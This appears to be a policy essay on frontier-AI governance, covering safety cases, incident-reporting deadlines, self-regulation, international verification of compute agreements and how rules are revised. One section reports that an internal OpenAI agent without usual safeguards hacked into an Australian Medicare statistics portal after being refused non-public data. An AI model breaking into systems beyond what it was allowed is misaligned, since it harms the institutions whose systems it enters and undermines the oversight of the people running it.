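A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A company with a launch date has an even stronger reason to make that assumption, so the reviewer should try to refute the case rather than just read it.

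OpenAI accepted something like this burden in September 2026, when it said it would resume training its most capable models only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The default was to stop, as in a safety case. But OpenAI itself judged whether its confidence was justified, and no outsider had the right to reject its argument.

### The late warning to Australia

OpenAI's conduct after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website shows what happens when no law sets a deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public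 health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of old agent runs. The company told nobody in Australia for another 29 days, until it emailed an inbox the public uses to report security flaws on 10 September. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

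Existing and proposed rules give an idea of how much sooner a duty to report could have brought the warning, counting from 12 August.

| Deadline | Taken from | Latest date for a report | Days earlier than OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | EU code, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 7 days | AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress | 19 August | 22 |
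| 15 days | California's SB 53 | 27 August | 14 |

However, none of these rules was written for this case. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably excludes a break-in to a statistics portal. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill in Congress would send reports to the American Commerce Department, but that alone would not warn an Australian agency. A useful reporting rule would cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, and require the developer to tell both the victim and a named authority in the victim's country.

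OpenAI blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes people's time, but a rule can allow a short first report and a fuller one later. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was better to inform people even with partial information, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

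A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government, whose systems had missed the intrusion, could have done that. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email reporting it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A developer that discovers its own breach will find it cheaper to stay silent if reporting costs more than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty for concealment must be more than ten times the cost of reporting. Lawmakers can do this by punishing concealment heavily and treating prompt reports leniently. A large fine for every reported breach could discourage companies from looking for breaches.

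The EU's experience is more encouraging. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their earlier hacking incidents before announcing them. The AI Act's duties already applied to the companies, and the Commission was days away from being able to impose fines. The law may not explain why the Commission was treated better, since the incidents differed in other ways, but the companies did at least know which regulator to notify.

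### The argument for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers can change their practices in days and understand their systems better than any official, and that premature laws would harm them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warns in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of differing state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

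Companies can act faster than lawmakers when they want to. This summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused risky work before most legislatures could have scheduled a debate. But OpenAI, which halted its training within days, took 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

Developers have most of the expertise, and a regulator that ignored it would write bad rules. The regulator can draw on it through secondments, expert panels and licensed auditors. Developers also have a conflict of interest, which their expertise doesn't remove.

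Self-regulation has worked well in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade every plant. The grades affect insurance costs, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. Operators had a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at any plant could have ended public support for them all. AI developers may come to see their own position the same way. But the nuclear institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant, and the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI developers.

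The most serious worry is premature rules, because detailed requirements soon go out of date. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by setting the result they want and leaving the method open, or by giving a law an expiry date. The June draft's audit and transparency rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. A duty to report break-ins is much less likely to go out of date, because it doesn't depend on how a model works. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty.

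## International bodies and the verification of agreements

Australia's parliament could question OpenAI's executives about the Medicare breach, but no Australian official would have the right to enter the company's offices in California and read its logs. An international body could employ inspectors with that right. It could also set a minimum standard for all its members, so that no country could attract developers with weaker requirements.

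Rival states would gain the most from an international body that verifies agreements. A government that fears losing a race has little reason to hold back its own developers unless it can see that other governments are holding back theirs. Verification lets each state confirm that the others are keeping an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that one state would struggle to check compliance alone because AI chips come from a global supply chain.

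### Proposed bodies

The mildest proposal is a scientific panel that gathers and publishes evidence. A panel can't inspect anyone, but it can narrow disagreement between states about how dangerous AI is. States that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept the same limits.

An agency that inspects AI could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare each member's nuclear material with what the member has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the IAEA leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent breaches to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so an AI agency that relied on the Council could do little about a breach by either.

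Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government's rules and inspectors met a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and would stop exporting AI chips to it. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter private laboratories, and non-members would have a commercial reason to join. The threat of a trade ban would work far better against a small country than against the United States or China, because banning trade with either would cut members off from many of the world's best models.

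Scholefield and colleagues compare several other proposals, which would move the most advanced work into a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's plan reserves training runs above 10^23 FLOP for the laboratory and prohibits any run above 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the laboratory's threshold at 10^24, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use a level of risk instead of a number. A single developer at the frontier would have no competitors, but members would still need to know whether another country was secretly training its own model.

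Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit a developer's models, information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States could sign without first agreeing that advanced AI is too dangerous to build, but they would have to agree on what an audit must show. Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence of safety instead, as in a safety case.

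The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in 2025 whose restrictions would not depend on an audit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as GPT-4, which took about 20 times the limit. MIRI concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist.

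| Design | Function | Membership | Power | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess the evidence | Experts from many countries | Publication only | Regular reports |
| Inspection agency | Set standards and check declarations | States, including those with the largest data centres | Enter sites and report breaches | Activity above an agreed threshold |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Check how well governments regulate | States that want to trade in AI | Withdraw a certificate, after which members limit trade | A government's rules fall short |
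| Joint laboratory | Develop the most advanced models | States that fund and run it | Sole right to develop above a threshold | High training compute or risk |
| Conditional treaty | Audit developers | States with safety institutes | Pause development | Compute threshold, then an unacceptable audit result |
| MIRI's agreement | Halt the race | Coalition led by the United States and China | Ban large training runs and some research | Entry into force |

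The choice of threshold largely determines how intrusive inspectors must be. In another proposal, Miotti and Wasil set the threshold at 10^21 FLOP, with a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review it. One A100 chip running at top speed would reach that threshold in about five weeks, so inspectors would have to track single chips. At 10^24 FLOP, they could look for a thousand chips working together for the same length of time. MIRI's proposal can leave very small clusters alone because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach its limit.

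### From a declaration to an inspection

Baker, Kulp and colleagues give the most detailed account of how verification might work. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so the methods it describes could miss a dangerous model run on a small scale.

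Verification starts with each state declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and the models that developers have trained there. Inspectors can then check these claims. If a state refuses inspection, other members can presume a breach, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

To count the chips, inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with what they find at declared sites, and use satellite images to look for large undeclared sites. The count will be wrong if smugglers divert chips or a factory keeps its records secret. American officials are already investigating possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says China has ordered few of the American chips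 it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. In November the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres abroad.

Confirming what the chips did is harder. Questioning a company's public chatbot would not be enough, because the company could keep another model for internal use, or recognise the inspectors and give them misleading answers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a site's declared jobs add up to all the work its chips did, which inspectors can estimate from measurements such as power use. Suppose a site with 10,000 A100s accounts for 95% of its capacity over 26 weeks. The missing 5% comes to 13,000 chip-weeks, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations at top speed. A 5% margin of error could therefore hide a training run more than twice as large as MIRI's agreement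 would allow.

Inspectors can also repeat part of the declared work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen intervals on computers they trust. If the developer faked 5% of the intervals, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one fake. If it faked 1%, the chance is 45%. Even when the developer is honest, the rerun may not match the original exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. A dishonest developer could also design code or data to pass the check.

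Site visits let inspectors count the chips themselves, check the sensors for tampering, and question staff separately to look for inconsistencies.

Some employees may know about a breach that no instrument detects. If 500 people know, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that somebody will. If only 20 know, the chance is about 10%. Whistleblowers may need protection from their own government as well as their employer, and a confidential way to reach the inspectors. Whistleblowing will probably become less reliable as AI systems take over more research, because fewer people at a developer will need to know about a breach.

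Intelligence agencies can search for what nobody declared, for instance by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. A state can do this without anyone's permission, but others may not believe its findings if it won't reveal how it got them.

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers. A full version of each layer could, in principle, verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
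|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some features are common, but secure versions need research and suppliers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, but the devices and the analysis need research |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show how hard chips worked, and inspectors repeat samples of the work | Possible to add to existing chips, but researchers need better ways to detect faked work |
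| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and with precedents, but accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information secretly | Available to a state acting alone, but hard for others to check |

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They want governments and companies to fund the research, run pilot programmes and invite outsiders to try to defeat the designs.

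### How much extra layers help

Suppose four independent layers each have a 40% chance of detecting a breach. All four miss it with probability 0.6^4, or 13%, so together they detect it 87% of the time. Six such layers would detect it 95% of the time.

Layers help less if they fail together. For example, a cheating state might learn the inspectors' plans in one case out of five and evade every layer. If each layer independently has a 50% chance of detecting the breach in the other four cases, it still detects 40% of breaches overall. Four layers together detect 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^4), or 75%, of breaches. If the layers always succeeded or failed together, four would detect no more than one.

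Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would pick the part of the system where detection is least likely. If four layers cover declared data centres but only intelligence agencies search for hidden ones, the cheat will build a hidden one and face a 40% chance of detection instead of 87%. Governments would then gain more from a second way to find hidden sites than from a fifth layer at the declared ones.

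More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each layer wrongly reports a breach at an honest site 5% of the time in a year, and inspectors watch 20 honest sites. With four layers at each site, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 98%. Requiring two layers to agree before anyone makes an accusation cuts that to about 25%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a real breach from 87% to 52%. A sensible agreement might let one alarm trigger a closer inspection and require more evidence for a penalty.

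### Lessons from weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Other states could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Under the earlier calculation, one of so many potential whistleblowers would have reported the programme almost at once. Each person's chance of speaking out is evidently much lower than 0.5% a year in a state that punishes disloyalty severely.

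Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and trade secrets. AI developers could make the same arguments against inspections of their own work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were a harder problem. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in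 the treaty's first 25 years, and such inspections deter little cheating if states are too cautious to use them.

The IAEA also used to concentrate on declared material. Its inspectors visited Iraq regularly and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors information about much more of a country's nuclear industry and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of nuclear material. The Protocol binds only the states that accept it, which is a good reason to put the right to search for hidden data centres into an AI agreement from the start.

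Nuclear inspections are an imperfect guide to verifying AI agreements. A thief has to carry plutonium away, but can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, so counting chips helps much less once training is over. Making bomb material also leaves physical traces, while a chip that trains a forbidden model may look just like one that trains a permitted model. Finally, the amount of material needed for a bomb stays much the same, and the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for decades. The computation needed for a given AI ability, however, may fall by a factor of three every year, so an agency that inspected only large data centres would miss more of the relevant training each year.

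IAEA inspections mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep theirs. An AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would exempt most of the leading developers. A better precedent for these two countries may be the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. But missiles are easy to count, and because they have no commercial use, neither country was risking an important industry.

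### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call to control frontier models. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they want mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea. But the call does not create that institution or define the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories.

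The UN already has two weaker arrangements. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly report. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI or has inspectors. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could supply evidence for a stronger body, though the American government may well ignore it.

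The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

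Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said a dialogue there would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials held that separate dialogue. Bessent said afterwards the presidents had agreed that no AI system should launch a major military action without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state report in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account also promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

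The military agreement would be very hard to verify. Neither country is likely to let the other watch its commanders make decisions, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds arguably counts as "involved". The agreement may still be useful if it leads each side to write rules for its own forces.

The incident channel is more practical, though it needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government first needs a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do it. The United States has no federal reporting system of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.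 New American chip restrictions, announced days before the Shenzhen meeting, have since added to the strain.

**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: AI that people can correct when it goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The independent checks could become a system of verification, but Britain has not yet specified who would do the checking or what access those people would have. Britain's AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

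AISI's own assessment gives Burnham a strong argument. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also stresses that it is highly uncertain whether AI will outrun human control.

American support is doubtful. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, but in September he had dismissed the need for any guardrail other than a strong and smart president. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit and declined to join its declaration, which the other members adopted anyway. They could do the same in Manchester, but a declaration without the United States would not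 reassure anyone about American developers. Funding is also a problem. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of America's testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. A compact that relied on national institutes for inspections would therefore have its weakest inspectors in the United States, where there is the most to inspect.

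### Sovereignty, spying, power and delay

Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that matter to their economies and armed forces. But they have accepted inspectors at chemical plants and even missile bases when they wanted the same access to a rival's. Certification would intrude less than international inspection because national regulators would do most of the inspecting, though neither system can force an unwilling great power to join.

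Espionage is a more serious worry, because a device that reads all the traffic between a developer's chips would be very useful for stealing its model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the equipment and analyse the data on small computer clusters that both can physically guard, so that inspectors learn only whether the developer complied. Nobody has yet tested such a system against a determined intelligence agency. Until someone does, states could begin with chip counts and total power use, which reveal much less but would also catch fewer breaches.

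Some of the proposed bodies could become dangerous themselves. A joint laboratory would control the world's most capable models, and whoever controlled it would have no competitor to restrain them. An inspection agency is safer because it owns no models, but it could gain similar power if its equipment could switch off members' chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and limiting verification to large-scale computing. These protections are easier to write into an agreement before the body has power to defend.

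International agreements are also slow. The IAEA took about six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, which would come a year after he announced his plan. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year.

States can move faster after a shock. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Security Council imposed new counter-terrorism duties on every UN member 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But those measures needed little new technology. After an AI disaster, governments could set up a whistleblower programme within weeks, while secure chips or network taps would be available only if engineers had already spent years building and testing them.

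## How rules can be revised without being weakened

Rules go out of date if nobody can change them, but making them easy to change also makes them easy to loosen. California's compute threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP until the legislature votes to change it, however cheap training becomes, whereas Anthropic could drop its general pledge to pause as soon as its own leaders agreed. A good procedure would let rule-makers respond quickly to new evidence without letting companies escape rules they find inconvenient. Such a procedure is difficult to design because people who want to escape a rule usually also claim to have new evidence.

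### How far a rule falls behind

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons have recently done. If lawmakers review a rule every two years, the measure doubles six times between reviews, reaching 64 times its starting level. If they review the rule every six months, the measure reaches only about 2.8 times its starting level. The example is only illustrative, because researchers dispute what METR's measure means, and a time horizon 64 times longer doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous.

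Frequent reviews help only if changes follow quickly. If lawmakers review a rule every six months but take 18 months to put each change into effect, the rule in force can still rest on evidence that is two years old, so the factor is again 64.

The EU took much longer than that to write its AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Act won't apply in full until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Even a measure that doubles every seven months, the slower rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, would grow about 380-fold in five years. The slow process did have the benefit of giving the other EU institutions time to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal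 lacked.

### Five ways to change a rule

A scheduled review starts on a set date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Usually an agency gathers the evidence and a legislature decides what to do, so the review changes nothing if the legislature ignores it. But reviews can make rules stricter. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

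Reviewers should also look at what companies have done to stay outside a rule. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that developers design products around regulatory categories, so compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere. He gives little evidence of how often this happens, but any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision, but it can also end a rule that almost everyone wants to keep. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them. One senator blocked a quick vote, the Senate left for its summer break, and the federal government lost its authority to inspect the plants. A sunset clause is safer on an exemption, because the protection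 returns if nobody acts.

Lawmakers can also let an agency change parts of a law when it decides a change is needed. The agency may do nothing, as the Commission did for months about its compute threshold, or it may use the power to weaken the law. The 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, but they guard against weakening by requiring that those laws protect people at least as well and that the overall level of protection not fall. The Commission makes that comparison itself, however, so the safeguard depends partly on whether anyone is willing to challenge its judgment in court.

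An if-then commitment states in advance what must happen if a particular event occurs. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must protect the weights against professional thieves before continuing. The duty starts when the danger appears, even if that is years earlier than expected. Most developers' safety frameworks contain such commitments.

These if-then commitments can fail when nobody can tell whether the "if" condition has been met, as with Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests. A rule can deal with this by treating an inconclusive test as a positive one. The commitments can also fail when the developer rewrites the "then", the action it promised to take. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.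 A regulator could prevent this by writing the commitment into a licence that the developer can't amend alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. A company applying to sell a device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a new review. For instance, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour-detection software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the software still finds at least 95% of tumours.

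Rost considers these plans the standout innovation in the FDA's system. They could suit routine updates to a frontier model, such as a little extra training with no new tools. But the FDA has mostly dealt with software that does one narrow job. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of which used generative AI. A general-purpose model could gain a dangerous ability that no test in its plan was designed to detect.

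Small approved changes can also add up. If a plan allows each version to perform up to 2% worse on a safety test than the version before it, the tenth update could perform 18% worse than the original. The plan should therefore compare every update with the version the regulator approved.

### The Montreal Protocol

States have had some success with this problem in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, recounts that stronger evidence against the chemicals came out soon after governments signed it. The drafters had expected the science to change, so they included a way to adjust the limits without negotiating a new treaty. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its current form, sets out four steps:

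1. Panels of experts report on the science, the technology and the costs, and governments use their reports to assess the limits at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
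4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice. No national parliament has to ratify it.

The third step originally required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave the most weight to the countries that used them most. The parties later replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities, in an amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme.

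The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required them to stop almost all use by 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some were very simple. In December 1995, governments tightened the limit on one group of chemicals by changing a figure in the formula from 3.1% to 2.8%, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. The change bound every party from 5 August 1996, according to a UN notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

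That took eight months, or about 14 including the six months' notice. This is fast for a treaty, but a capability measure that doubled every four months would grow about elevenfold in 14 months.

The quick procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding another requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. The amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

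The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. If the treaty organisation's executive council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the official notice. If any state objects, the full conference of members decides. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The lists did not yet include that family of chemicals. The conference added it in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

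### What AI rules could copy

An AI agreement could keep its main duties in the treaty and put compute thresholds, required tests and dangerous capabilities in an annex that is easier to change. Changes to the annex should bind all members without ratification, as adjustments under the Montreal Protocol do. The quick procedure should also cover adding new dangers, as it does for chemical weapons, because AI regulators are likely to meet dangers that nobody has listed, while ozone negotiators mostly had to lower limits on chemicals they already knew about.

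Reviews of AI rules would need shorter intervals than the ozone treaty's four years, which allow 12 doublings at the four-month rate, a factor of 4,096. The Montreal Protocol also lets a party request an extraordinary meeting, which takes place if a third of the parties support it within six months. An AI agreement could let its expert panel call a meeting within weeks.

Measurement would be a bigger problem. Governments can count tonnes of a chemical, estimate how much ozone each tonne destroys, and check the atmosphere to see whether the limits are working. No comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI model. A majority could therefore impose a limit based on weak evidence, and the outvoted states would find it hard to accept. One response is to make changes automatic only when they depend on facts that can be checked fairly well, such as falling training costs, and let an expert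 panel judge less certain matters after publishing its evidence.

States also have practical reasons to stay in the ozone treaty when they lose a vote. The treaty restricts trade with non-members and helps developing countries pay to comply, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products. AI developers would have no obvious substitute to sell if rules slowed frontier AI. The United States and China would probably refuse to let a majority bind them unless they would lose something by leaving the agreement, such as access to chips.

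### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

The Montreal procedure allows "adjustments and reductions", so the parties could vote to raise a limit as well as lower it. An asymmetric rule would make tightening quicker than loosening. For example, a regulator might be able to add a dangerous capability to its list with 30 days' notice, but have to publish its reasons, obtain an outside review and win a two-thirds vote of its board before removing one.

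California already has a mild version of one of these requirements. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the requirement is the same whether the change tightens or loosens the framework, and nobody can reject a poor justification.

Requiring a larger majority to change a rule blocks some good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a board has nine members who judge independently. Each has a 40% chance of supporting a mistaken loosening of the rules and a 60% chance of supporting a justified one.

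| Votes needed | Mistaken loosening passes | Justified loosening passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 6 of 9 | 10% | 48% |

Requiring the sixth vote prevents about 17 of every 100 mistaken changes proposed, but also blocks about 25 of every 100 justified ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the extra vote is worth it only when a mistaken loosening does more than 1.5 times as much harm as keeping an unnecessary restriction. That is easy to believe of safeguards against engineered diseases, which could kill millions of people, but less obvious for rules on software that sorts job applications.

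### The EU's delay as a test

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to start a year later. The amending regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and it became law eight months later, six days before the first duties would have started.

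Lawmakers had practical reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and published the first standard in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", but also mentions reports of lobbying by technology companies and objections from Washington. Both the missing standards and the pressure may have influenced the decision.

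An asymmetric rule would probably have allowed the delay. Lawmakers published their reasons, and the EU's data protection authorities gave an outside opinion. Most EU laws already need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, and a majority in Parliament. If the AI Act had included a special requirement, lawmakers could have repealed it in the same vote that approved the delay. Asymmetric rules are more useful for restraining agencies and companies, which can't rewrite the law that governs them.

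A duty to justify each change separately might still have narrowed the delay. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a duty to prove that a system is accurate enough, since companies don't know what proof the authorities will accept. They are a weaker reason to postpone duties to keep logs or assign a competent person to supervise the system. The regulation postponed all these duties together.

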